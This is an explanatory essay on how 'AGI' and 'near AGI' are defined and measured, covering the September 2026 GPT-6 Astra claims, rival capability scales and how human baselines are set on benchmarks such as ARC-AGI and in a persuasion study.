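# Near AGI: what the term means, and how we could tell whether AI has surpassed people

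## What AGI has meant, and why the question became pressing in 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, such as reading a contract, planning a trip, proving a theorem or working out what a colleague wants. Definitions differ on which people it must match, on which tasks, and how well. The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, such as a chess program that can beat every living player but can do nothing else. "Near AGI" is a looser label for a system close to AGI in ability, however much time or effort closing the remaining gap may take. There is no test for AGI that all sides accept. Even so, in September 2026 the president of the AI company OpenAI and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia both said they thought AGI was here.

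### The term and its definitions

The ambition to build AGI predates the term. In 1947 Alan Turing imagined machines that could do any job of a human computer (a person who calculated for a living) in a ten-thousandth of the time, and in 1955 John McCarthy started the Dartmouth summer project to study how machines might simulate human intelligence. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a blog essay on the history of the idea, describes how the results fell far short of this ambition, since the programs that worked, such as those that played backgammon, each did only one thing.

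The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appears in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could be used in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. *AGI*, an overview by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, quotes the same passage with the words "industrial or military" before "operations", which the DeepMind version lacks. Those words tie the first definition to industry and the military.

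Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, came up with the phrase again in 2001, when Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book. (The jasmi.news essay gives the year as 2002 and credits both men. Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, co-wrote the DeepMind paper, so the earlier date presumably comes from his own memory.) Goertzel and his circle wanted a name for their cause as much as a title. The 1990s had been a low point for the field, when anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase", as Goertzel tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. The book, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007. It described AGI, without reference to people, as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their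 creation". Legg later moved toward a comparison with people, explaining in 2023 that they are the most natural reference point for judging how complex a task is.

By then AGI had become a corporate goal. METR cites statements of intent to build it from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which compares AI with human workers rather than with the brain. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from "Emerging", roughly equal to an unskilled person on non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", better than every skilled person. METR, writing well before the models of 2026, put ChatGPT and Google's Gemini at the lowest level. In their 2026 paper, Burnell and colleagues divide thinking into ten faculties, including perception, memory,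 reasoning, learning and social cognition, and propose measuring where a system falls in the distribution of human scores on each.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI series of tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, after accounting for what was built into it, how much practice it has had, and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. He has resisted defining AGI by the tasks a system can already do. On his view, learning a task from three examples is stronger evidence of intelligence than learning it from a million.

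| Idea | Source | What a system has to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the brain | Gubrud, 1997 | Rival the brain in complexity and speed, and serve wherever an operation needs human intelligence | How to compare a machine's complexity with a brain's |
| Doing most cognitive tasks | The common definition in METR; the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues | Match or exceed people on the vast majority of tasks that need thinking | Which people, and how many weak spots a system may have |
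| Doing most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Outperform people at most such work, with a high degree of autonomy | How much is "most", and whether physical work counts |
| Learning new skills efficiently | Chollet; in part Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | Learn tasks its makers did not prepare it for, from little practice | How much efficiency is enough |

A system can satisfy one row and fail another. Suppose a model has trained on so many examples of office work that it outperforms clerks, paralegals and analysts, but it needs weeks of retraining whenever a job changes. It would have a fair claim to being AGI under OpenAI's charter but would score poorly on Chollet's measure. A system that learns quickly but hasn't yet been taught anything useful would score well on Chollet's measure and have little claim under the charter.

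People have also come to use the term for a wider range of things. jasmi.news argues that definitions have moved toward what companies can measure and achieve, and relays a report that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems capable of reaching $100 billion in profits. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence, an intelligence beyond any human's, or something about consciousness. Two people can therefore agree that AGI is close while one expects a profitable product and the other expects superintelligence.

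In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) use "illusion of consensus" to describe the false impression that people who share a word also share a goal. They decline to define AGI themselves, and they want researchers to drop it as the field's guiding aim. One can agree that the consensus is illusory without agreeing that the field should drop the goal. They themselves exempt DeepMind's paper on levels of AGI from this criticism, because it openly calls for examining the disagreements.

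### Models, benchmarks, harnesses and human baselines

Claims about AGI rely on test results, and a reader needs four terms to follow them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI pretrained the model on more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), and that one of the company's vice presidents called this its largest training run "by far".

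A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, drew particular attention. Each task puts the system into an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. The system has to work out the rules and the goal, and then achieve the goal.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. The same Astra model took ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness removes the model's reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies compete on equal terms. Astra scored 62.7% with it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. (Forlini gives 66%.) Astra scored 99.9% with the other harness, which ARC Prize calls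 a provider adapter and which lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

The fourth term, the human baseline, is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. Human testers solve essentially all of the ARC-AGI-3 environments, and ARC Prize also counts the actions they need. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

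Astra therefore falls well short of people on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, but matches them with the other and needs about half the moves. One argument for allowing the adapter is that people playing the game also remember what they just tried. But developers of rival models didn't have access to it, so the 99.9% is little help in comparing Astra with those models. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that this awkwardly makes the intelligence credited to a model depend on its harness, much like calling a person more intelligent for using a calculator. They also recommend giving the people in a baseline the same instructions and tools as the system.

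### The statements of September 2026

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page, lists other results besides ARC-AGI-3, including 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. Astra scored lower on tests closer to office work. Business Standard reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow.

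At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," as quoted in Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He did not declare AGI on the company's behalf. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition, then closed the briefing with the words quoted in that headline. He also acknowledged that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Forlini adds that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now saw it arriving in pieces, possibly starting with Astra's ability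 to operate a computer.

Headlines stated Greg Brockman's claim about AGI more firmly than he did, as in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Only days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing term (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted on X that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 of his company's chips. "AGI has arrived," he wrote. He congratulated OpenAI and added that another 400,000 GPUs would come online next. Brockman replied that the AGI era was beginning, whether one dates it to "this model, the last one, or the next one". ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026), a Japanese report, reproduces both posts. Brockman's wording is broad and vague. "The last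 one" was GPT-5.6 Sol, which by Forlini's figures scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so that benchmark can hardly have been his measure of AGI.

This was Huang's second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Between the two declarations, he had dismissed the term as effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*. Nvidia gains if customers believe that more chips bring AGI, which doesn't make Huang wrong but is a reason to ask for evidence. In their reported remarks, neither he nor Brockman named a test that a system must pass. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that such a claim needs a clear definition and convincing proof that a system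 meets it, according to a Ukrainian report, UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*. ARC Prize also denied that its own benchmark had proved that AGI had arrived.

The term AGI now attracts a lot of investment (Musser speaks of trillions of dollars) and a good deal of fear. Yet the phrase "AGI era" has no written threshold, and by Brockman's account no contract depends on it any longer. OpenAI's safety policy, by contrast, does set a threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release for more safety testing, then judged it to be its first model at that level and limited its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Outsiders can dispute that judgement because they know what "Critical" means.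 Later in the year OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science.

At an Amazon conference on 1 December 2026, Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe and that progress would keep accelerating through 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He did not say in the reported remarks that AGI had arrived.

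The September argument mixed three questions that need separate answers. What does it mean for a system to be near AGI when people define AGI differently? Why is it hard to know whether AI already exceeds people, even with scores as high as Astra's? And what evidence would someone who believes Huang and someone who believes Marcus both have to accept?

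## The term "near AGI" and the terms that compete with it

"Near AGI" has no agreed definition, and it isn't clear who coined it. Most writers use it as ordinary English ("we are near AGI") and don't say how they would measure the distance. Apaydin's undated blog post *Near AGI* instead uses the phrase as the name of a period, "a long plateau" on which AI systems are powerful and useful in many fields but not general in the way people are. Apaydin expects the systems to keep improving during this period, but through refinement rather than discovery, because the next step would be to understand the brain well enough to replicate it, which Apaydin thinks will take a long time.

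Apaydin's evidence for the plateau was that new models had stopped shocking people. That no longer holds, as GPT-6 Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 shows. But the idea behind the definition doesn't depend on the forecast, because a system could come close to human generality and then stay there for years.

People also use "AGI" itself loosely. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, has observed that it often means fairly general AI at near-human level. *Four Phases of AGI*, an essay for policymakers, says people apply the term to everything from advanced chatbots to incomprehensibly superhuman systems, though most seem to mean something around human level. If AGI already means "roughly human level", then a system near AGI is AGI, and the word "near" adds nothing. "Near" is informative only if speaker and listener share a definite standard for AGI.

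### Near in ability and near in time

"Near" can refer to ability or to time. A system is near AGI in ability if it can already do almost everything that AGI would have to do, which anyone with access to the system can test. AGI is near in time if somebody is going to build it soon. That is a forecast, and whether it comes true depends on money, chips, luck in research and whether companies keep training new models.

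A model that matched skilled people at every kind of mental work, except that it couldn't retain what it learned last week, would be near AGI in ability. Engineers might close the gap in six months with better note-taking software, or they might need a kind of neural network that nobody has invented, and the model's successors could remain near AGI for a decade. The model's test scores today would be the same in both cases.

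Conversely, a system can be far from a goal in ability just before another system gets close to it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored far below the human testers on ARC-AGI-3, but the next model closed most of the gap, although this is only one benchmark and not AGI.

This is part of why people looking at the same models give such different dates. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* cites two predictions made within weeks of each other in 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated that AGI was around a decade away, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected AI to outdo Nobel laureates in many fields by the end of 2026 or 2027. They weren't forecasting quite the same thing, but they can't have differed much over what models could do at the time.

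Ability is the better thing for the label to describe, because people can check it.

### The levels of AGI

The best-known alternative is the scale that Google DeepMind researchers first published in 2023. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) rates a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. The scale leaves out physical tasks but includes metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so it may do much better on some.

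| Level | Performance required | Examples of narrow systems | Examples of general systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services that pass small tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (as of 2023) |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
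| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

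Above the Emerging level, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with "skilled adults", meaning people who have the skill in question. Most adults can't program, so a model that programs better than 90% of all adults could still be worse than the median programmer.

The scale also shows how much the meaning of "near AGI" depends on the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches many existing definitions, including the one Legg popularised, while OpenAI's charter better matches Exceptional AGI. A system at the Expert level, which beats 90% of skilled adults at most mental tasks, would therefore be one level past AGI by Legg's definition but only near AGI by OpenAI's.

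Morris told Scientific American that people appreciate having "a very practical, empirical definition" (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). But Morris and colleagues don't supply the set of tasks, and they hesitate to say what share of them a system must pass, except that it will be very high and probably not 100%. Nobody can assign a level to a system without those two things, and Morris and colleagues themselves describe the table's entries for general systems as approximate.

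Those entries are also old. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* points out that even the paper's 2025 update rates AI as Emerging, not Competent, but the update keeps a passage that dates this judgement to September 2023, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* has since called GPT-6 Astra "competent AGI". Forrester uses its own definition, in which "competent" is the first of four stages, so the label doesn't mean that AI has moved from level 1 to level 2 on the paper's scale. Forrester also sells advice to companies that are wondering what to do about AI.

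### Other names for the same region

Gordon Worley's "minimum viable AGI" describes much the same systems as near AGI but counts them as AGI. In *agi is here*, written roughly two weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, Worley (2026) listed four abilities he would have expected of AGI back in 2018: novel reasoning, making original plans, achieving goals, and being "flexible enough to meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". He thought the new models clearly had the first three. They couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich, which counts against the fourth, but he blamed this on their harnesses and the state of robotics rather than on the models.

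Worley concedes that this isn't the AGI people expected. The models still couldn't keep learning after training, lacked some human senses, and had no bodies. He claims only that they are just general enough for the label to start applying. His evidence is his own daily use of the models to write code, where he could hand over more work than he would expect of a junior engineer. That's a good reason to take them seriously as programmers, but they are unusually strong in that field. His fourth criterion is also generous, since it requires a system to attempt most tasks but sets no success rate.

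The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale based on time instead. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at recognising objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would have to do so at exam papers, short articles and most of the separate tasks in office jobs, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects or carrying out a plan such as founding a company. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can nearly always break longer projects into parts. He added a second number for levels beyond that. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*, and superintelligence is something like a (one year, eight billion)-AGI.

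When Ngo published the scheme in 2023, he judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from being one-hour AGIs. The scheme improves on "near AGI" by using a unit of time, so people who disagree about whether a system is a one-hour or a one-day AGI at least know what they disagree about. It still relies on the phrase "most cognitive tasks", so someone has to choose the tasks.

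In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) classifies general-purpose AI by skill and independence. General-purpose AI can adapt to many tasks, including some it never trained for. Human-competitive general-purpose AI, or "weak" AGI, performs at the average human level and sometimes above it. His examples are OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both long since overtaken. Expert-competitive general-purpose AI, or "partial" AGI, does most tasks at the level of a human expert but with limited autonomy. Full AGI does roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, on its own, and learns new ones efficiently. Aguirre admits that this is a very high standard. No person meets it, and he compares full AGI to a large collection of top experts.

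He also requires autonomy, so a system that does excellent work only under supervision falls short of his full AGI. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale from capability, because people may build a very capable system and choose not to let it act alone. Their approach seems better to me for measuring how near a system is to AGI, since otherwise a company could move its model further from AGI just by requiring a manager to approve its work. But autonomy is also partly an ability, since a system that needs help every twenty minutes has to be supervised, whatever people would prefer.

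*Four Phases of AGI* divides AGI into four broader bands. Below-human AGI is capable across many tasks but tends to be worse than people on average. Human-level AGI can do a wide range of the valuable tasks people normally do. Moderately superhuman AGI regularly does things that no known person could have done, and superintelligent AGI would win a struggle for power against all of humanity. The essay describes the bands as blurry, with widths that may differ greatly, and compares the human-level band to visible light, a thin slice of the electromagnetic spectrum. If that comparison is right, the successors of a system near AGI might pass through human level quickly and end up well above it.

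*Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* (Duraisamy, 2026) uses the term in its title for expert-level competence that covers many cognitive tasks but has gaps between them. The term reflects the unevenness of current systems, and the paper judges a system by what it gets done rather than by what it is.

### Four imagined systems

A definition is easier to judge when we apply it to specific cases. It helps to start with four hypothetical systems, because real ones are messy and people already have opinions about them.

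Whether a system that reaches 95% of human level on everything is near AGI depends on what 95% means. Suppose people's scores on a test follow a bell curve with an average of 100, and the system scores 95. If about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, the system beats roughly 37% of them and is an ordinary, slightly below-average performer. If two thirds score between 98 and 102, it beats fewer than one person in a hundred. It would be strange to say that a system is close to matching people when almost everybody outperforms it at everything. So the distance to AGI should be measured in percentiles, as in the DeepMind scale, and not in percentages of a score. In the first case, the closest rival term is "below-human AGI", but "near AGI" is more informative because "below-human AGI" also covers much worse systems.

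A system that is superhuman on nine dimensions and helpless on the tenth is harder to classify. Duraisamy's "jagged" label fits it best, but whether it is near AGI depends on which dimension is missing. A system that can't interpret pictures can still draft contracts, prove theorems, run a payroll and do most other mental tasks. One that remembers only the last few minutes would struggle with almost any job that takes longer than that. Averaging the ten abilities into one score, as *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does with its own ten domains, would give both systems the same result if the abilities were weighted equally.

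Morris and colleagues give conflicting guidance on such a system. A level requires a certain performance on *most* tasks, which the system without vision may well achieve. But they also write that to show something isn't an AGI at a given level, one need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. On a strict reading of that rule, the system doesn't qualify, and some people would go further and say that an AI with any such gap is just a very good narrow AI. The definition of near AGI is easier to apply here, because "near" allows for gaps. We only have to count the tasks that a gap rules out, rather than the dimensions on which the system does well.

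The next case is a system equal to the median adult at everything and to no expert at anything. It fits Aguirre's definition of "weak" AGI in his table of AI types, where the standard is the average human. (His main text sets a much higher standard for the same category, the level of a typical professional.) On the DeepMind scale, the system is only Emerging. Like the median adult, it can't read an X-ray or write a program, and it would rank near the bottom among people who can. Anyone whose standard is the ordinary adult should call this system AGI without qualification, but anyone who follows OpenAI's charter should say it isn't close. Employers pay for most valuable work because the median adult can't do it without training.

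The last system equals experts for an hour but not for a month. Ngo's t-AGI suits this case and would class the system as roughly a one-hour AGI. The other schemes don't handle it well, since they measure how well a system does a task and not how long the task takes. A calculation suggests that a month's work demands much greater reliability. Aguirre notes that to complete a 20-step task correctly about half the time, a worker has to get each step right 97% of the time. If an hour of work contains 20 steps, a month of 160 working hours contains 3,200, and the same success rate would require getting each step right about 99.98% of the time. Real workers notice and repair many of their mistakes, so the true requirement is lower. Still, the system would need either far fewer errors or a much better way of catching them, and it isn't obvious that more of the same training would supply either.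 Whether the system counts as near AGI therefore depends on the job, since it could be close to what someone needs for an hour's legal advice and still be far from able to run the law firm.

### Whether the label is worth keeping

Several writers would rather not use terms like these. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, the term usefully indicated a direction, away from programs that could only filter spam or recognise zip codes. AI abilities have since risen unevenly, so today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. If abilities had risen evenly, systems would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences between definitions wouldn't have mattered much. In Toner's terms, today's systems are inside the cloud,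 so the term no longer indicates a direction.

This is a serious problem for "near AGI" in particular, because "near" makes the most sense when it refers to a definite point. The term has every ambiguity of "AGI", plus another about what counts as near. Toner also quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's complaint that people interpret phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in massively different ways, which applies just as well to "most cognitive tasks". Toner would have people name the change they expect, such as AI that does all of AI research without people, or AI that could keep itself supplied with power and chips.

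In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion on national security grounds. They don't expect a clear point at which AI becomes AGI, since it might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes. They want governments to watch for three abilities instead: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. An AI that can help make a dangerous virus is a threat even if it can't do simple household tasks. OpenAI's handling of Astra supports this approach, because the company limited access because of a cybersecurity threshold, without regard to whether Astra was AGI.

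Later in 2025, though, Dan Hendrycks became the lead author of *A Definition of AGI*, as AI Frontiers notes. The paper defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. He and his co-authors had objected that AGI was vague, and defining the term is one way to fix that, so he hadn't quite changed his mind. But the paper suggests that he found a general term useful in some way that a list of dangerous abilities wasn't.

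Blili-Hamelin and colleagues considered that remedy and rejected it. They credit Morris and colleagues with a thoughtful attempt and admit that better definitions might avoid some of the problems they describe. But they argue that "intelligence" and "generality" imply being good for everything, so even a careful definition will feed hype once people use the term outside the paper. They also think a single grand goal works against having many specific ones. They warn of "generality debt", in which researchers praise a tool for being general and put off deciding what it is for. Most of these objections are to AGI as a goal, whereas "near AGI" is a description. The objection about hype still applies, because a company can advertise a "near AGI" model without committing itself to anything that a customer could check.

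The best reply is that a term can be worth having even if its boundaries are vague. Dusk has no exact starting minute, for example, but drivers know when to turn on their headlights. Toner herself grants that people get by with fuzzy concepts such as justice and freedom. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard contested terms as bad in themselves, and they cite privacy as a concept that can adapt to new circumstances because people disagree about it.

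The reply works better when "near AGI" describes a group of systems than when it describes a single one. Suppose a company says its model matches the median skilled adult at tasks of up to a day, except those that depend on remembering earlier work. Outsiders can test that claim, and adding "so it is near AGI" gives them no more information. The label is more useful for the group of systems good enough that people with reasonable definitions disagree about whether they are AGI. That group didn't exist when all AI was narrow. It now includes GPT-6 Astra, which Huang calls AGI while Marcus asks for proof.

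## "Human level": which people, working under what conditions

Most definitions of AGI compare a system with people. But people's abilities vary widely, and the same person does better with more time, better tools or practice. "Human level" can therefore mean a score that most adults would reach or one that no single person has ever reached.

### Which people

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for people under 20, gives a small example of the problem. Each contestant tackles six problems worth seven points each. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), a page of official results, lists two members of one national team with 35 and 31 points. Their average is 33. Taking the better of their two answers to each problem gives 39, because the student with 31 points earned four on a problem where the other earned none. A system that scored 36 would beat each student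 but fall short of their combined best answers.

Across a whole population, at least six bars have some claim to the name "human level".

| Bar | What a system has to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | Do better than half of all adults | Most adults have no training in most skilled work, so the bar is very low there |
| Median skilled worker | Do better than half of the people who have the skill | Someone has to decide who has it |
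| 90th percentile | Do better than nine in ten members of a stated group, as at the Expert level of Morris and colleagues | The result depends on the group |
| Best individual | Do better than the top performer | The top score tends to rise as researchers test more people |
| Team | Match people who share the work and check each other | The team can be any size |
| Best person for each task | Match the top performer on every task in the set | No single person could do it |

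Definitions often set the last bar by accident. The forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* points out that "anything a human can do" sounds like ordinary ability but requires the abilities of a genius. The post proposes setting the bar for AGI at the average person and using "superintelligence" for a system that can do everything the best people can. One commenter replied that a definition most people meet is too low, since the interesting things humanity does take abilities that most people lack. The two positions address different questions. An ordinary person is a sensible comparison for deciding whether a machine can think about as broadly as a person, but predicting whether it will speed up drug research requires comparing it with the people who do that research.

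Whether we compare AI with one person or with everybody combined can be enough to change the verdict. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argued that a single system combining the AI programs of the time would outperform any individual on average across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity as a whole. His average includes many problems that nobody needs to solve, so it measures usefulness poorly. But the choice of comparison also matters in practical work. A program that translates between hundreds of languages does something no single translator can, even if some human translator does better in each pair of languages.

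The best individual is an awkward standard because the top score depends on how many people are tested, and may partly reflect luck. The best of a thousand people will usually outscore the best of fifty. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the highest score in a human sample, but they use the 99th percentile instead because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

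### Time, tools, practice and attempts

Even when everyone agrees on which people to compare AI with, their score depends on the conditions they work under. Practice matters most for skills that few people have learned. Another commenter on the forum post noted that most people don't know the rules of chess, though we would expect an AGI to play a decent game, and proposed comparing AI with the median person after a month of training. For many tasks, that standard would be far higher than the untrained median but wouldn't require special talent.

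The number of attempts also matters. If tries are independent, someone with a 60% chance of solving a problem on each try has an 84% chance of solving it within two tries and about 94% within three. A developer can have a model generate hundreds of answers and submit only one, so a reader needs to know whether a score reflects a first answer or a selected one.

Testing people and models under identical conditions, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, can still favour one side. A model can write a page in seconds, so a ten-minute limit lets it do far more than a person. Whether that is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. An employer will want the extra speed, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model argues better than people has to control for it.

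### The human testing of ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports testing candidate puzzles on 407 people, who worked alone at computers in a conference room. They earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved.

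The participants attempted test grids 13,405 times and succeeded 62% of the time. Chollet and colleagues report a success rate of 66% in another count of attempted grids, and 75% when they aggregate the results by task.

Chollet and colleagues also correctly report that people solved 100% of the tasks. Between two and ten people attempted each task in the final set, and at least two of them solved it, because the researchers had removed the tasks that fewer than two people solved. The 100% shows that some members of the public can solve each puzzle without special training, which is what the researchers wanted to establish. It doesn't show that any one person could solve them all.

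People's average score on a set of puzzles can be much lower than the share of puzzles that at least two people solve. Suppose ten people each have a 62% chance of solving any given puzzle, independently of one another. They will average about 62%, yet about 99.9% of the puzzles will be solved by at least two of them, even if nobody removes the hard ones.

ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, has the same ambiguity. Two people scored 97% and 98% on its private tasks and together solved all of them, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *H-ARC* (2024), a larger study, gave each public task to about ten people recruited online, who had three tries. Of these tasks, 98.8% were solved by at least one person. According to the paper, this percentage would probably rise with a thousand people per task, or with unlimited tries. A threshold based on whether anyone solves a task therefore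 depends partly on the researchers' budget.

A model that scored 80% on ARC-AGI-2 would be above human level if human level means the average attempt, but below it if it means the whole group of testers. The choice of definition made no difference in May 2025, when the best models in Chollet and colleagues' table scored 3%. It starts to matter when a system gets close, which is also when people start asking whether the system has reached human level.

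### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with more kinds of people than most studies have. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a human or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group, who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

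| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Change in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, a week to prepare | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
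| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, about 16 hours of paid research and 8 of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Every group but the first also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues for everyone. In their coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Comparing people and AI within each experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over the debaters shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1 after the coaching. (The table's figure of 4.6 pools several experiments.) The debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

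AI also outperformed the best individual persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect separately, and the highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, about four points below AI's average.

AI owed much of its lead to volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6), and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. AI's large advantage without those limits matters more to a campaign that wants to change minds by text chat, while the restricted result matters more to someone who wants to know whether AI makes better arguments. The human persuaders all worked alone, and a team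 that divided up the writing might well have closed some of the gap.

The rules limited the human persuaders' tools as well. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, but this also stopped people from pasting in passages they had prepared, which they could do in a real campaign.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the chat, each person could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

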